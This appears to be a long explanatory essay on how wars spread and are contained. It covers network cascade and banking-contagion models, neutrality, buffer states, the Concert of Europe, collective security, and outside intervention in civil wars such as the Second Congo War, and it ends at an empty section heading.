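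In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) studied cascades in general, with examples including hit films and a 1996 power failure in the western United States. Every node in his model starts switched off. A node switches on permanently when the share of its neighbors that are on reaches its threshold. Neighbors are linked nodes, which need not share a border.

Suppose six states each have a threshold of one-third, meaning that a state joins a war once at least one-third of its neighbors are fighting. The states form two separate groups of three, with a link between every pair in the same group. If one state goes to war, each of its two partners has half of its neighbors at war and joins. The war stops there, with three states fighting. With a single link between the groups, the war spreads to all six. The state at the far end of the link has three neighbors,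 one of them at war, which just meets its threshold. It joins, and its two partners follow.

Adding still more links can stop the spread. If all six states are linked to one another, each has five neighbors, so one state at war is only a fifth of any other state's neighbors, and no other state joins. But if two states go to war at the same time, they make up two-fifths of each remaining state's neighbors, and all four join.

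| Network | States at war if one starts | States at war if two start |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate groups of three | 3 | 3 if in the same group, otherwise 6 |
| The same groups with one link between them | 6 | 6 |
| Every pair linked | 1 | 6 |

The fully linked network is robust yet fragile, meaning that its links absorb a small shock but spread a large one. Watts uses the phrase slightly differently, for networks in which a shock no larger than many earlier ones can suddenly spread to almost everyone because of where it starts.

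For large networks, Watts worked out when one node can start a cascade that reaches a sizable share of all the others. The nodes that matter at first are those that switch on after a single neighbor does. *Local cascades induced global contagion* gives the definition: a node with k neighbors is in this class if its threshold is above zero but no more than 1/k. Let pₖ be the share of nodes with k neighbors, ρₖ the chance that such a node switches on after one neighbor does, and z the average number of neighbors. In a random network, a large cascade is possible if

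Σ k(k − 1) ρₖ pₖ > z

A cascade that reaches a node along one link can leave by the node's other k − 1 links if the node switches on. k appears twice in the sum because well-connected nodes are also easier to reach. Dividing the sum by z gives the average number of new links open to the cascade for each link it has followed. If this number is above 1, the cascade can keep growing, as a cluster of wars could if each war set off more than one other.

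The next table gives this number for random networks in which every node has a threshold of one-fifth, so a node with five or fewer neighbors switches on once one of them does.

| Average number of neighbors | New links per link followed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 0.3 |

Large cascades are possible only when nodes have between about one and just under six neighbors on average. Whitney explains in *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary* that the network breaks into pieces below this range, and that above it most nodes have so many inactive neighbors that a single active one makes little difference.

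Watts checked this by running 1,000 simulations for each setting on networks of 10,000 nodes. Near the upper limit, almost every shock died out quickly but a few spread very widely, which makes such cascades especially hard to predict. The best-connected nodes were much more likely than average ones to start a large cascade in sparse networks, but not in dense ones. Large cascades were more likely when nodes varied more in their thresholds and less likely when they varied more in their number of neighbors.

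These limits apply when a cascade begins with one node or very few. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* points out that enough starting nodes can cause a large cascade whatever the threshold. For war, this suggests that several conflicts breaking out together could be more dangerous than the same conflicts years apart.

### What bank failures add

Economists have studied the same question in banking, where the links are loans and deposits between banks. In a 2000 model by Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale, banks in four regions hold deposits in one another to insure against sudden withdrawals. If each region's banks hold deposits in only one other region, an unexpected shortage of cash can spread from region to region until all the banks fail. A complete network, in which each region's banks hold deposits in every other region, can survive the same shock because each region takes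 a smaller share of the loss.

In 2010 Prasanna Gai and Sujit Kapadia applied a version of Watts's method to banks. In their main example, a bank's loans to other banks make up 20 percent of its assets, and its capital, which absorbs losses, equals 4 percent. A bank that divides its loans equally among four borrowers loses 5 percent of its assets if one of them repays nothing, and it fails. With ten borrowers it loses 2 percent and survives. More links therefore made contagion less likely, but contagion in a well-connected system could spread to nearly every bank. In *On Watts' Cascade Model with Random Link Weights* (2012), Hurd and Gleeson extended Watts's model to links of different sizes, since banks lend more to some borrowers than to others.

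In a 2014 article, Matthew Elliott, Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson distinguished two ways firms can become more connected. They can add partners, or they can depend more heavily on the partners they have. Adding partners at first makes failures spread farther, because it joins separate parts of the network. Past some point, it makes failures spread less, because each firm depends too little on any one partner to fail with it. Heavier dependence also has mixed effects, because it exposes a firm more to its partners but less to its own bad investments.

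In 2015 Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi showed that the safest network depends on the size of the shock. For small shocks, the complete network is the most stable and a ring is the least stable. For shocks above a certain size, the complete network becomes as fragile as the ring, and networks made of weakly connected groups are safer than either.

The reason is that dense links spread a loss across more banks, which makes a small loss harmless but can make every bank fail if the loss is large. Suppose there are seven banks, each with capital of 4, and one fails, leaving its creditors to share a loss equally. If the other six are all creditors, a loss of 12 costs each of them 2, and they all survive. A loss of 30 costs each of them 5, and they all fail. If the failed bank had only two creditors, in a group cut off from the other four banks, both creditors would fail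 in either case, but the other four banks would be safe.

### How far the comparison with war holds

Europe's alliances before 1914 seem to have formed a robust yet fragile network. The great powers got through several Balkan crises without fighting one another, even though the network of their ties was close to its densest in 1913. Then one more crisis brought nearly all of them into a war. A link between two groups can also spread a local war to a region that would otherwise have stayed out of it, as in the example of the six states.

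However, a researcher would have to show that the shock in 1914 was larger than earlier ones to use the banking result. An economist can measure a bank's loss before knowing which other banks will fail. Nobody has a similar measure for a political crisis, and it would be circular to call the 1914 shock large because a world war followed. The Balkan crises also differed in what Austria-Hungary demanded and what Germany advised, so they were not just shocks of different sizes to the same network.

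Governments also have more choice about joining a war than banks usually have about failing. A bank whose losses exceed its capital can't decide to stay solvent, but a government can refuse to fight even when its allies are at war, as Italy did in 1914. It can also foresee a cascade and try to stop it, bargain over the terms on which it joins, or change sides. In Watts's model, a node can only switch on, and each active neighbor makes that more likely. In a real war, one ally's entry may make another less likely to join, because its help is no longer needed. In the 1930s, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that the others would stop Germany.

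The banking results compare how different networks cope with a loss that has already occurred. Links between banks do little to stop a borrower outside the network from going bankrupt, but alliances may deter the initial attack, which could offset their tendency to widen wars. Each model leaves out part of the problem. In Jackson and Nei's model, countries deter attacks but know in advance who would win, so no war grows through miscalculation, while the nodes in Watts's model pass on a shock but cannot prevent it.

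Banks also have a lender of last resort, a central bank that can create money and lend it to a sound bank that has run short of cash. This can stop a panic before other banks fail. No institution can supply security to threatened states in the same way. The United Nations Security Council can authorize force, but any of its five permanent members can veto this, and they are the states most likely to matter in a general war. A great power that guarantees a weaker state's safety puts its own forces at risk, so its help can widen the war.

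Watts's condition also assumes a very large, sparse network in which a node's neighbors are rarely linked to one another. Europe had six great powers in 1914, and many of their partners and rivals also had ties with each other. In a group this small, one government's decision can change the outcome, and an average over thousands of random networks does little to predict what that government will do.

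## Keeping wars local through neutrality, buffer states, concerts and collective security

A war stops spreading as soon as a state that might have joined it stays out. Governments have tried to keep states out by making a country neutral, by leaving a weak state as a buffer between two strong ones, by consulting in a concert of great powers, and by collective security, in which every member promises to resist an attack on any other. Collective security differs from the other three because it tries to prevent a war by threatening to make it larger.

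### Belgium's neutrality in 1870 and 1914

A neutral state promises to help neither side and to keep both armies off its soil. If the belligerents believe the promise, neither has to occupy the country to stop the other from doing so. A guarantee adds a penalty for invading, because outside powers promise to defend the neutral state. Neutrality should hold as long as both belligerents think they would gain less from crossing the country than they would lose by making new enemies.

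The treaties of April 19, 1839 made Belgium an independent and permanently neutral state. Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia guaranteed the arrangement, but the treaties did not specify what a guarantor had to do if someone broke it. *Primary Documents*, an online introduction to the text, interprets the treaties as binding Britain to defend Belgium. But William Gladstone, the British prime minister in 1870, denied that a guarantee binds every signatory regardless of its situation when the time comes to act, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

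France declared war on Prussia in July 1870. That month a draft agreement came to light under which Prussia would have helped France take Belgium, and Gladstone's government decided not to rely on the old guarantee of Belgian neutrality. On July 30, Britain offered to help each side drive out the other's army if it entered Belgium. Gladstone described the offer to the House a week later, according to Hansard. Prussia signed on August 9, according to The London Gazette's *Treaty between Her Majesty and the King of Prussia*, and France signed two days later.

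The treaties limited Britain's commitment to fighting inside Belgium, kept it out of the general war, and were to lapse twelve months after the peace. The MP Ralph Bernal Osborne thought it absurd to expect the fighting to stay in Belgium, because a great power at war with Britain would strike wherever Britain was weakest. He also asked what would happen if both belligerents invaded. Gladstone replied that the 1839 guarantee might have left Britain to defend Belgium alone, whereas the new treaties assured it of help from the army of whichever belligerent had not invaded.

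Belgium stayed out of the war, but this was an easy test of the treaties. France had already lost its first large battles when it signed, and Prussia was winning without using Belgian roads. The most dangerous moment came at Sedan, a few miles from the border, where German forces trapped a French army on September 1. Some French soldiers escaped into Belgium, where Belgian troops disarmed them, and the fighting did not cross the border.

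The route through Belgium mattered far more in 1914 than in 1870, because Germany's plan for beating France depended on it. On July 31 Britain asked both countries whether they would respect Belgian neutrality. France said yes and Germany avoided answering. Britain had backed its request with a threat in 1870, but it made none this time because the cabinet had not agreed to fight. A threat might have swayed Bethmann, the German chancellor, but his generals had no other plan ready for a war with France and expected to win before Britain's small army could matter. The guarantee then helped widen the war, because the invasion of Belgium persuaded most of the doubtful British ministers to support entering it.

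Germany did stay out of the Netherlands. Schlieffen had wanted to march across Dutch territory too, but Moltke dropped that part of the plan, partly because neutral Dutch ports would be useful if Britain blockaded Germany.

The protection a neutrality guarantee gives depends on who has promised what, as Luxembourg shows. The powers neutralized it in 1867 under a collective guarantee, which British ministers soon interpreted as obliging Britain to act only if the other guarantors did. In December 1870 Bismarck accused Luxembourg of breaking its neutrality and threatened to stop respecting it. The Austrian chancellor answered that the guarantors had to judge the complaint. *Neutrality*, an early account favorable to such agreements, cites this exchange as evidence of their power. Prussia did not occupy Luxembourg then, but Germany did on August 2, 1914, and Britain did not go to war over it.

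Defense Priorities, an American think tank, argues that agreed neutrality would shield Ukraine from intervention and keep it out of other countries' wars. It lists Belgium among the countries that flourished as neutrals. Belgium did flourish for 75 years, but Germany invaded it in 1914 and again in 1940, after it had returned to neutrality.

### Whether buffer states keep rivals apart

A buffer state is a weaker, independent country between two stronger rivals. It needn't be formally neutral. As long as it survives, the rivals' armies do not face each other across a border, so a minor clash between them is less likely and a surprise attack takes longer. But each rival has to worry that the other will take the buffer first.

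Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, tested whether this fear leads to the death of buffer states. She defines state death as a country's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Controlling for power, alliances and the change in international politics after 1945, she found that buffer states were significantly more likely to die than others. She attributes this to a commitment problem, because even if both rivals would prefer the buffer to survive, neither can bind itself to leave it alone. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest*, writes that about a quarter of all states died violently between 1816 and 1945, and that countries between rivals were especially at risk.

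Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, argued that territorial disputes predict state death more reliably than buffer status does. Valeriano later explained in Good Authority's *Yes, Ukraine is still in crisis* that Fazal had counted states as buffers even when the rivals were very far apart. If the rivals are close neighbors, he wrote, the state between them is indeed likely to die, and buffers of any kind tend to get into territorial disputes. So the disagreement is partly about how buffer states die.

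The most recent evidence favors Fazal. *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter of Douglas Lemke's book *How States Die*, also covers state-like entities without diplomatic recognition. It finds strong evidence that buffers are more likely to die, and no evidence that territorial disagreements explain both why they are buffers and why they die. Buffers also lose wars more often, which explains some of their higher risk of death.

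None of this settles whether buffers keep wars local, because a buffer can disappear without a war between the rivals it separates. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided part of Poland in 1772 largely to avoid fighting one another over Russia's gains from the Ottomans. The partition succeeded in preventing a larger war, but it was a disaster for Poland, which had disappeared entirely by 1795.

*Titans that Clash and a State that Buffers* (Doğan, Karagözoğlu and colleagues, 2022) uses a game to work out when a buffer state survives. A passive state lies between two aggressive ones, which can't reach each other until one of them captures it. The captor and its rival may then fight for the whole territory. If they do, a side with probability p of winning can expect to gain p² times the territory's value, after subtracting the resources it uses to fight.

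Suppose each rival's own land is worth 4, the buffer is worth 2, and a rival that starts the second war loses 0.5 by doing so. The table shows what happens if one rival takes the buffer.

| Captor's chance in a war with its rival | What happens after the capture | Value to the captor | Does the buffer survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | The rival attacks | 0.9 | Yes, because keeping 4 is better |
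| 50% | Neither attacks | 6 | No |
| 90% | The captor attacks | 7.6 | No |

In the model, the buffer is safe only if capturing it would provoke a war in which the captor was at a disadvantage, for example because its army was spread too thin. If the rivals are evenly matched after the capture, the buffer disappears and peace continues. The model assumes that a buffer physically separates the rivals, so it isn't evidence that real buffers do. Its buffer also makes no choices, unlike Belgium in 1914, which could have let the German army through.

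Afghanistan illustrates the case both for and against buffer states. Britain and Russia never fought each other there, but Britain invaded it in 1839 and 1878 because it feared Russian influence. Thailand lasted as a buffer between British and French colonies until 1941, when, according to Boston Review's *Making Stalemate a Goal*, it stood between Japan and the oil Japan needed. Drawing on a historical survey, the article reports that buffers typically collapsed once great-power rivalry outweighed the benefits of keeping them. This is plausible but hard to use for forecasting, because the collapse is often the first clear sign that rivalry outweighs those benefits.

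### How the Concert of Europe worked

After defeating Napoleon in 1815, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed to meet periodically, and France joined them in 1818. This arrangement, known as the Concert of Europe, had no permanent staff or voting rules. Its members broadly accepted that none of them should change the territorial settlement alone, and that a dispute likely to draw them all in should go to a conference first.

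Consultation could make even an armed intervention less alarming. When the Belgians revolted against Dutch rule in 1830, the five powers opened a conference in London. The Belgians offered their throne to a son of the French king, who declined it because Britain objected. The Dutch invaded in August 1831, and a French army drove them out. In a different decade this might have started a general war, but the French went home under pressure from the other powers.

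The powers also compensated one another, so that one state's gain did not leave its rivals weaker. Russia imposed a harsh peace on the Ottoman Empire after defeating it in 1878. At the Congress of Berlin that summer, the other powers cut back Russia's gains, and Austria-Hungary obtained the right to occupy Bosnia. Such compensation usually came from the territory of a weaker country. The occupation of Bosnia also created the conditions for the Bosnian crisis of 1908.

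The members restrained one another most directly by staying close to a partner they distrusted. After the Greeks rebelled in 1821, Austria and Britain persuaded Tsar Alexander I not to attack the Ottomans by appealing to the unity of the alliance. The historian Paul Schroeder has written that many alliances of the period served to manage allies as much as to oppose enemies. Germany gave up that kind of control over Austria-Hungary in July 1914.

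All this required governments to value general peace above local gains and to let each other retreat without humiliation. The Concert could not compel a great power that refused. It last worked at the London conference of 1912–13, and a year later Germany declined to attend another.

### The wars of 1853 to 1871

The Concert failed to prevent five wars involving great powers in eighteen years, yet none became general.

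| War | Great powers fighting | Other belligerents | What the remaining powers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimean War, 1853–56 | Britain and France against Russia | Ottoman Empire, Sardinia | Austria threatened Russia; Prussia stayed neutral |
| Italy, 1859 | France against Austria | Sardinia | Prussia mobilized but did not fight |
| Denmark, 1864 | Prussia and Austria against Denmark | None | Britain hosted a conference, which failed |
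| Austro-Prussian War, 1866 | Prussia against Austria | Italy, smaller German states | Proposed a congress, which never met |
| Franco-Prussian War, 1870–71 | France against Prussia | Other German states | Agreed to consult before leaving neutrality |

The Crimean War spread the furthest, even though the great powers had consulted the most over it. Russia occupied the Ottoman provinces of Moldavia and Wallachia in July 1853. Diplomats from the other four great powers drafted a compromise in Vienna, which Russia accepted. The Ottomans asked for changes. Britain and France dropped the compromise after a leaked Russian document showed that Russia read the text as giving it wide rights over the empire's Orthodox Christians. The Ottomans declared war in October, and Britain and France joined them in March 1854, after Russia had destroyed an Ottoman squadron at Sinope. Sardinia joined them in 1855.

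Austria did most to limit the fighting in the Crimean War. In the summer of 1854 it made Russia withdraw from Moldavia and Wallachia and put its own troops there, which closed the land route between the Russian and Ottoman armies in Europe. The British and French then took the war to the Crimea. Talks in Vienna continued on and off while the armies fought. In December 1855 Austria threatened to enter the war, and Russia accepted Austria's terms the next month. By then Sweden had signed a defensive treaty with Britain and France, so more countries might well have joined the war if it had continued.

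The habits of the Concert partly explain this. The allies fought for limited terms, and a neutral great power could put them forward. But Austria also had its own reasons to stay out, since it was short of money and its territory would have become the main battlefield. Prussia had little at stake in the war.

The Concert explains much less about why the Austro-Prussian War of 1866 stayed local. Austria would attend a congress only if the powers ruled out territorial gains in advance, and the proposal collapsed. Austria instead secured French neutrality by secretly promising to give up Venetia. Russia did not help Austria because it had not forgiven Austria's conduct in the Crimean War. Prussia won within weeks and took no land from Austria itself, so Austria had less reason to keep fighting and seek new allies. No other great power joined the war, though more than twenty smaller German states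 took sides.

In 1870 the neutrals did cooperate. Gladstone told parliament that they all wanted to "restrict and circumscribe the area of the war". That August Britain and Italy agreed that neither would leave neutrality without first informing the other, and Russia and Austria-Hungary made similar promises. This made it harder for France to recruit them one at a time. Still, Austria-Hungary had stronger reasons than these promises for staying out. Russia had indicated that it would act if Austria-Hungary helped France, and Prussia's victories in August made France a poor partner. Russia then used the war to escape the limits on its Black Sea navy that it had accepted in 1856, which suggests that it did not stay neutral out of loyalty to the Concert.

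These wars stayed local mainly because they were short and the states likely to join distrusted each other. Keeping them local evidently did not require a working concert. Bismarck, who planned two of them, preferred to avoid congresses and took care to isolate each opponent before fighting it.

### Collective security and its critics

The Concert served the great powers and left smaller states at their mercy. The League of Nations, founded in 1920, offered every member protection. Under Article 16 of its Covenant, a member that went to war in breach of its promises was treated as having attacked all the others. They were to cut off trade with it at once, but the League's Council could only recommend military action, not order it. Under the United Nations Charter of 1945, the Security Council decides whether someone has broken the peace and can order sanctions or authorize force.

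For collective security to work, governments must agree on who the aggressor is, have enough combined strength to defeat it, and be willing to bear losses in a quarrel that may not concern them. Edwin Borchard, an American professor of international law, argued in the 1930s that such a system would turn every local war into a general one. He thought the older law of neutrality was better at confining wars because it let uninvolved states stay out. The political scientist Richard Betts made a similar argument in a 1992 article, *Systems for Peace or Causes of War?* He doubted that members would keep their promises, and argued that if they did, a minor war would become a major one.

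Defenders reply that a credible promise prevents the first attack, so there is no war to widen. Suppose an aggressor would gain 10 if the other members did nothing and lose 40 if they all fought. It will attack only if it thinks they are less than 20 percent likely to fight. If there is no chance they will fight, the war stays local but the victim loses. An aggressor that knows the chance is well above 20 percent will not attack.

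The danger Borchard saw, that collective security would turn local wars into general ones, is greatest when members are neither certain to fight nor certain to stay out. If there is a 15 percent chance that they will fight, the aggressor attacks, and about one such attack in seven becomes a general war. A general war can also start if the members are determined to fight but the aggressor doesn't believe it. A promise that governments only half mean can therefore be worse for peace than a firm one or none.

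### Ethiopia, Korea and Kuwait

Italy invaded Ethiopia on October 3, 1935. Within days the League of Nations found that Italy had broken the Covenant, and about fifty members agreed to sanctions. They banned arms sales and loans to Italy and stopped buying its exports, but they did not ban oil sales, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. The United States, which was not a member, could have supplied the oil anyway. Italian forces took Addis Ababa in May 1936, and the League lifted the sanctions that July.

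The League did not turn the war between Italy and Ethiopia into a general one, but Borchard's argument still helps to explain what happened. Britain and France held back because they feared that stronger measures would lead to war with Italy, which they hoped to have on their side against Germany. Keeping the war local harmed Ethiopia, and Britain and France still lost Italy as a partner.

UN members did fight in Korea. North Korea invaded the South on June 25, 1950, and two days later the Security Council recommended that members help the South repel the attack. The Soviet Union could have vetoed this but was boycotting the Council over China's seat. Sixteen of about sixty members, including Ethiopia, eventually sent combat troops. This turned a war between two Korean governments into one with many parties, as the critics had feared.

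The most dangerous expansion came later, when the UN forces went beyond their original purpose. By early October they had driven the North Koreans back across the 38th parallel, the old dividing line. They then advanced north to unify the country, and China entered the war. China might have stayed out if the UN forces had stopped at the parallel. The United States afterwards refused to extend the war to Chinese territory, and the fighting remained in and around Korea.

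Iraq occupied Kuwait on August 2, 1990. The Security Council ordered sanctions four days later, and in November it authorized force if Iraq had not left by January 15. More than thirty states joined the American-led coalition. Iraq fired missiles at Israel, hoping to draw it in and split off the coalition's Arab members, but Israel held back at the United States' request. The ground offensive took four days in February 1991, and the coalition stopped once Kuwait was free rather than marching on Baghdad.

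| Case | Did members fight the attacker? | How far the war spread | Result for the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, 1935 | No, partial sanctions only | It did not spread | Conquered |
| Korea, 1950 | Sixteen did | Many parties, then China; confined to one region | Restored, after three years |
| Kuwait, 1990 | More than thirty states did | Many parties; confined to one region | Restored, after seven months |

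Collective action does add belligerents, as its critics argued, but it need not produce the general war they predicted. In Korea and Kuwait, most governments chose not to fight, and the United States supplied most of the outside force. It had its own interests in both places and might have fought without a UN resolution. Kuwait was also an unusually favorable case because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no great power willing to defend it. Fazal credits the coalition against Iraq with reinforcing the norm against conquest but, given Russia's power, does not think that norm is worth a third world war over Ukraine.

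All three cases begin with an attack, so they can't show how many attacks the promise prevented. The attackers also had reason to expect a weak response, so none of the cases tested a promise that the attacker believed. A crisis that stopped early is more informative. In October 1925 Greek troops invaded Bulgaria after a border shooting. The League's Council told them to withdraw, and Greece did so and paid compensation. But the great powers agreed and Greece was weak, so an old-fashioned concert might have worked as well.

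Long-term trends are no easier to interpret. Violent state death almost ceased after 1945, as it would if a norm against conquest were working. Fazal notes that nuclear weapons, the division of the world between two superpowers and the growth of trade arrived in the same period, and she thinks they helped the norm to take hold. To separate the norm's effect from theirs, researchers would need records of which governments abandoned planned attacks and why. Such records are rare, and officials seldom write down which threat persuaded them.

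### How collective security differs from an alliance

Politicians often call NATO a system of collective security, but it is an alliance against attack from outside.

| Arrangement | Who makes the promise | Against whom | How automatic it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive alliance | The signatories | Outside attackers, often a known rival | The duty begins with an attack, but members usually choose how to help |
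| League of Nations | All members | Any member that broke the Covenant, and some outsiders | Trade sanctions on paper; military action only by recommendation |
| United Nations | All members | Any state that breaks the peace | None until the Security Council decides; five states can veto |

Allies usually know whom they may have to fight, so they can plan together and station troops in advance. Members of a collective security system don't know who the next aggressor will be, and they may have to act against a friend. For example, the League asked France to punish Italy nine months after the two countries had settled their colonial disputes in the hope of working together against Germany.

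The veto rules out the worst case that Borchard and Betts described. The Security Council can't order its members into a war against the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France, because each of them can veto the resolution. A country attacked by one of them must therefore rely on allies or voluntary help, as Ukraine has since 2022.

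## How civil wars draw in outside states

Alliances and collective security mainly concern attacks by one state on another, but most armed conflicts today take place inside a single state. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research project, counted 65 active conflicts involving at least one government in 2025, according to WKNO FM's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026). Eight were between states, and in the other 57 a government was fighting rebels in its own country.

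UCDP calls a civil conflict internationalized if another state sends troops to help one side or both. In 2018, 18 of 50 civil conflicts were internationalized. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), which analyzes the same data, reports more internationalized conflicts in the figures up to 2025.

Some of the eight conflicts between states also grew out of civil wars. UCDP treats whoever holds the capital as the government, and the Houthis took Yemen's capital in 2014 during a civil war. UCDP therefore recorded their fighting with the United States and Britain in the Red Sea as a conflict between states.

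### How a civil war crosses a border

Refugees can spread a war if fighters live among them. Idean Salehyan and Kristian Gleditsch found in 2006 that countries with refugees from a neighboring state were more likely to have a civil war of their own, although very few refugees take part in violence. Rebels also cross borders to rest and train where their government's army can't easily follow. By Salehyan's count, more than half of the rebel groups active since 1951 used territory outside the state they were fighting. The government may then raid the rebels' camps, which brings its soldiers into conflict with the host state.

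Ethnic groups often live on both sides of a border, so a government may face pressure at home to help its citizens' kin abroad. Other governments support rebels simply to hurt a rival. In the 1990s Sudan armed the Lord's Resistance Army against Uganda, while Uganda armed the Sudan People's Liberation Army against Sudan, so each could weaken the other without sending its own army.

An outside state may send troops at the government's invitation or against its will. Invited troops fight only the rebels, at least at first, while a state that sends troops to help the rebels is at war with the government.

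### When a backer becomes a party to the war

*The internationalization of intrastate conflict* (2026) counts troops, arms and intelligence alike as outside support, but they carry different risks for the state that provides them.

| Support | What the rebels gain | Likely response of their government | Does UCDP count the backer as a party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctuary | Bases that are hard to attack | Raids across the border | No |
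| Arms, money or training | The means to fight longer | Arming the backer's own rebels | No |
| Troops | Soldiers or aircraft in combat | Fighting the backer directly | Yes |

International law sets a high threshold for treating outside support for rebels as war between states. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua by arming and training the Contra rebels. But it also held that supplying rebels with weapons is not an "armed attack", which would entitle a state to defend itself by force and ask its allies for help. In 1999 the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held that a civil war becomes international if an outside state has "overall control" of a rebel force, meaning that it helps organize and plan the force's operations as well as paying for them.

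A government that arms rebels can badly harm a rival without giving the rival's allies a clear duty to fight. This makes proxy support attractive, and is one reason such support seldom draws in one ally after another, as happened in 1914.

### Evidence that civil wars spread

Gleditsch argued in 2007 that most research on civil war wrongly treated each country as a closed unit. He estimated a country's risk of civil war from its own features, its ties to neighboring states and conditions in the region. The ties and regional conditions strongly affected the risk, even after he allowed for the country's own features.

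Neighboring countries often have civil wars at the same time, but they also tend to share poverty and weak government, which could explain the pattern without any contagion. In a 2008 article, *Contagion or Confusion?*, Halvard Buhaug and Gleditsch found that a war next door still raised a country's risk of civil war after they accounted for such features. They expected the risk to be higher where a country was more exposed to the fighting, for example through a longer border, but did not find this. The risk was higher where an ethnic group in the country had kin fighting in the neighboring war, and it came mainly from separatist wars. Neighbors may still share conditions that nobody has measured, a problem that also affects tests of whether wars cluster in time. However, an unmeasured regional shock would not obviously affect countries with ethnic ties to the rebels next door more than others.

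Civil wars also lead to clashes between governments. Salehyan found in 2008 that two states were more likely to have a militarized dispute if one hosted rebels fighting the other. Existing hostility may explain part of this link, since a government is more likely to shelter the rebels of a state it already opposes. Another 2008 study, by Gleditsch, Salehyan and Kenneth Schultz, examined whether outsiders attack because a civil war has left a state weak. They read accounts of the disputes and found that most of the added risk of a dispute came from disagreements over the civil war itself, including over intervention and raids on rebel bases. Opportunism of the kind that brought Italy into the Second World War was less important.

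### Whether intervention prolongs civil wars

Patrick Regan studied 150 civil conflicts from 1945 to 1999, of which 101 had outside intervention. He found that intervention tended to prolong them, though support for one side did so less than neutral intervention. Dylan Balch-Lindsay and Andrew Enterline examined 152 civil wars from 1820 to 1992 and found that wars lasted longest when outside support was evenly divided between the two sides.

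David Cunningham argued in 2010 that an outside state with its own aims has to be satisfied before a civil war can end, so the local parties may be ready to settle while their backer is not. States that join wars between other states create the same problem.

Stephen Gent argued in 2008 that outside states tend to help governments that face strong rebels. Such wars would probably have been long and hard to win even without outside help, so simply comparing wars with and without intervention makes it look less effective than it is.

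### The Second Congo War

The war that drew the most African states into one country began with refugees. In 1994 Hutu extremists in Rwanda killed nearly a million people, most of them Tutsis. A Tutsi-led rebel army then took power, and more than a million Hutus fled to Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo). Many of the killers hid among the refugees in the camps and clashed with local Tutsis.

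Rwanda and Uganda led a coalition that helped Laurent-Désiré Kabila overthrow Zaire's dictator, Mobutu Sese Seko, in 1997. Kabila soon resented their influence, and in the summer of 1998 he dismissed his Rwandan chief of staff and ordered both countries' troops to leave. Rwanda and Uganda then armed a new rebel movement, the Rally for Congolese Democracy (RCD), which took control of eastern Congo. Rwanda also flew soldiers across the country to attack the capital from the west, but Angolan and Zimbabwean troops stopped them.

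| State | Side | Main reasons historians give |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | Rebels | Hutu militias in eastern Congo; lost influence; minerals |
| Uganda | Rebels | Ugandan rebels based in Congo; minerals |
| Angola | Government | Fear that its own rebels, UNITA, would use Congo as a base |
| Zimbabwe | Government | Business interests; President Mugabe's regional standing |
| Namibia | Government | Ties with Angola and Zimbabwe |
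| Chad | Government | Encouragement from Libya |
| Sudan | Government | Rivalry with Uganda |

Three of these states had enemies who used or might use Congolese territory as a sanctuary, which explains who entered the war better than any treaty does. Angola, Namibia and Zimbabwe signed a defense pact with Kabila's government only in April 1999, about eight months after they began fighting for it. Minerals may better explain why some armies stayed than why they came. United Nations investigators later described large-scale looting by the Rwandan and Ugandan armies, but that doesn't show they entered for profit.

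Both camps broke apart. Rwandan and Ugandan troops fought each other around the city of Kisangani in 1999 and 2000, killing more than 600 civilians, and the RCD split into two factions, one backed by each country. Kabila's son Joseph, who succeeded him in 2001, promised in 2002 to stop supporting the Hutu rebels. The war officially ended in July 2003, but fighting in the east continued.

### A model of allies and enemies in Congo

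König, Rohner and colleagues (2017), in *Networks in Conflict*, used this war to study how one group's fighting affects another's. In their model, armed groups compete for shares of a fixed prize, such as land and mines. Each chooses an amount of fighting effort, x, and its share of the prize is its strength divided by the total strength of all groups. The strength of group i is

xᵢ + β × (its allies' total effort) − γ × (its enemies' total effort)

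Each group wants the largest share it can get after subtracting its own effort. It can fight less and still keep its strength when an ally fights more, but it has to fight harder to keep that strength when an enemy fights more.

Suppose three groups compete for a prize worth 100. If all are neutral, each spends 22 on fighting, or about 67 in total. If two of them are enemies and γ is 0.1, the total rises to 74. If those two are allies instead and β is 0.1, it falls to 61. The model takes the groups in the war as given, so this result doesn't contradict the evidence that allies widen wars. A new ally may let its partners fight less while adding its own army to the war.

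König and colleagues estimated β and γ from 4,676 violent events between 1998 and 2010, which involved 80 groups, including 11 foreign armies and 18 foreign militias. They identified 96 pairs of allies and 118 pairs of enemies from expert accounts and records of who fought beside whom. Groups with a common enemy were more likely to be allies, as structural balance theory predicts, but groups with a common ally were less likely to be allies.

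Each enemy's fighting is both a cause and an effect of the other's, so comparing the groups' activity directly would be misleading. König and colleagues used rainfall instead. Heavy rain makes farming more rewarding and roads harder to use, so a group tends to fight less when its home area has a wet year. If its enemies also fight less, after allowing for rain in their own areas, the group's reduced fighting is the likely reason.

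Their main estimate is that a group took part in one more violent event for every 12 additional events involving its enemies, and one fewer for every nine additional events involving its allies. Neutral groups had almost no effect. A clash between two enemies counts toward the activity of both, so they repeated the analysis without the clashes between a group and its own enemies and got similar results.

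In *Empirical Challenges with Peers-of-Peers Instruments in the Linear-In-Means Model*, Canen and Chadha (2026) dispute how much the data can show. Most groups had few allies or enemies, so rain in other groups' areas may predict too little of the fighting for ordinary margins of error to be reliable. König and colleagues had checked for this problem and found none in their main analysis. Canen and Chadha used methods designed to work even when the prediction is weak, and found that the plausible ranges for both effects included zero and that most had no upper or lower limit. These methods tend to produce wide ranges, which don't mean that the effects are zero, but the results make the figures of 12 and nine much less certain than they first appeared.

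### Removing groups and making peace between them

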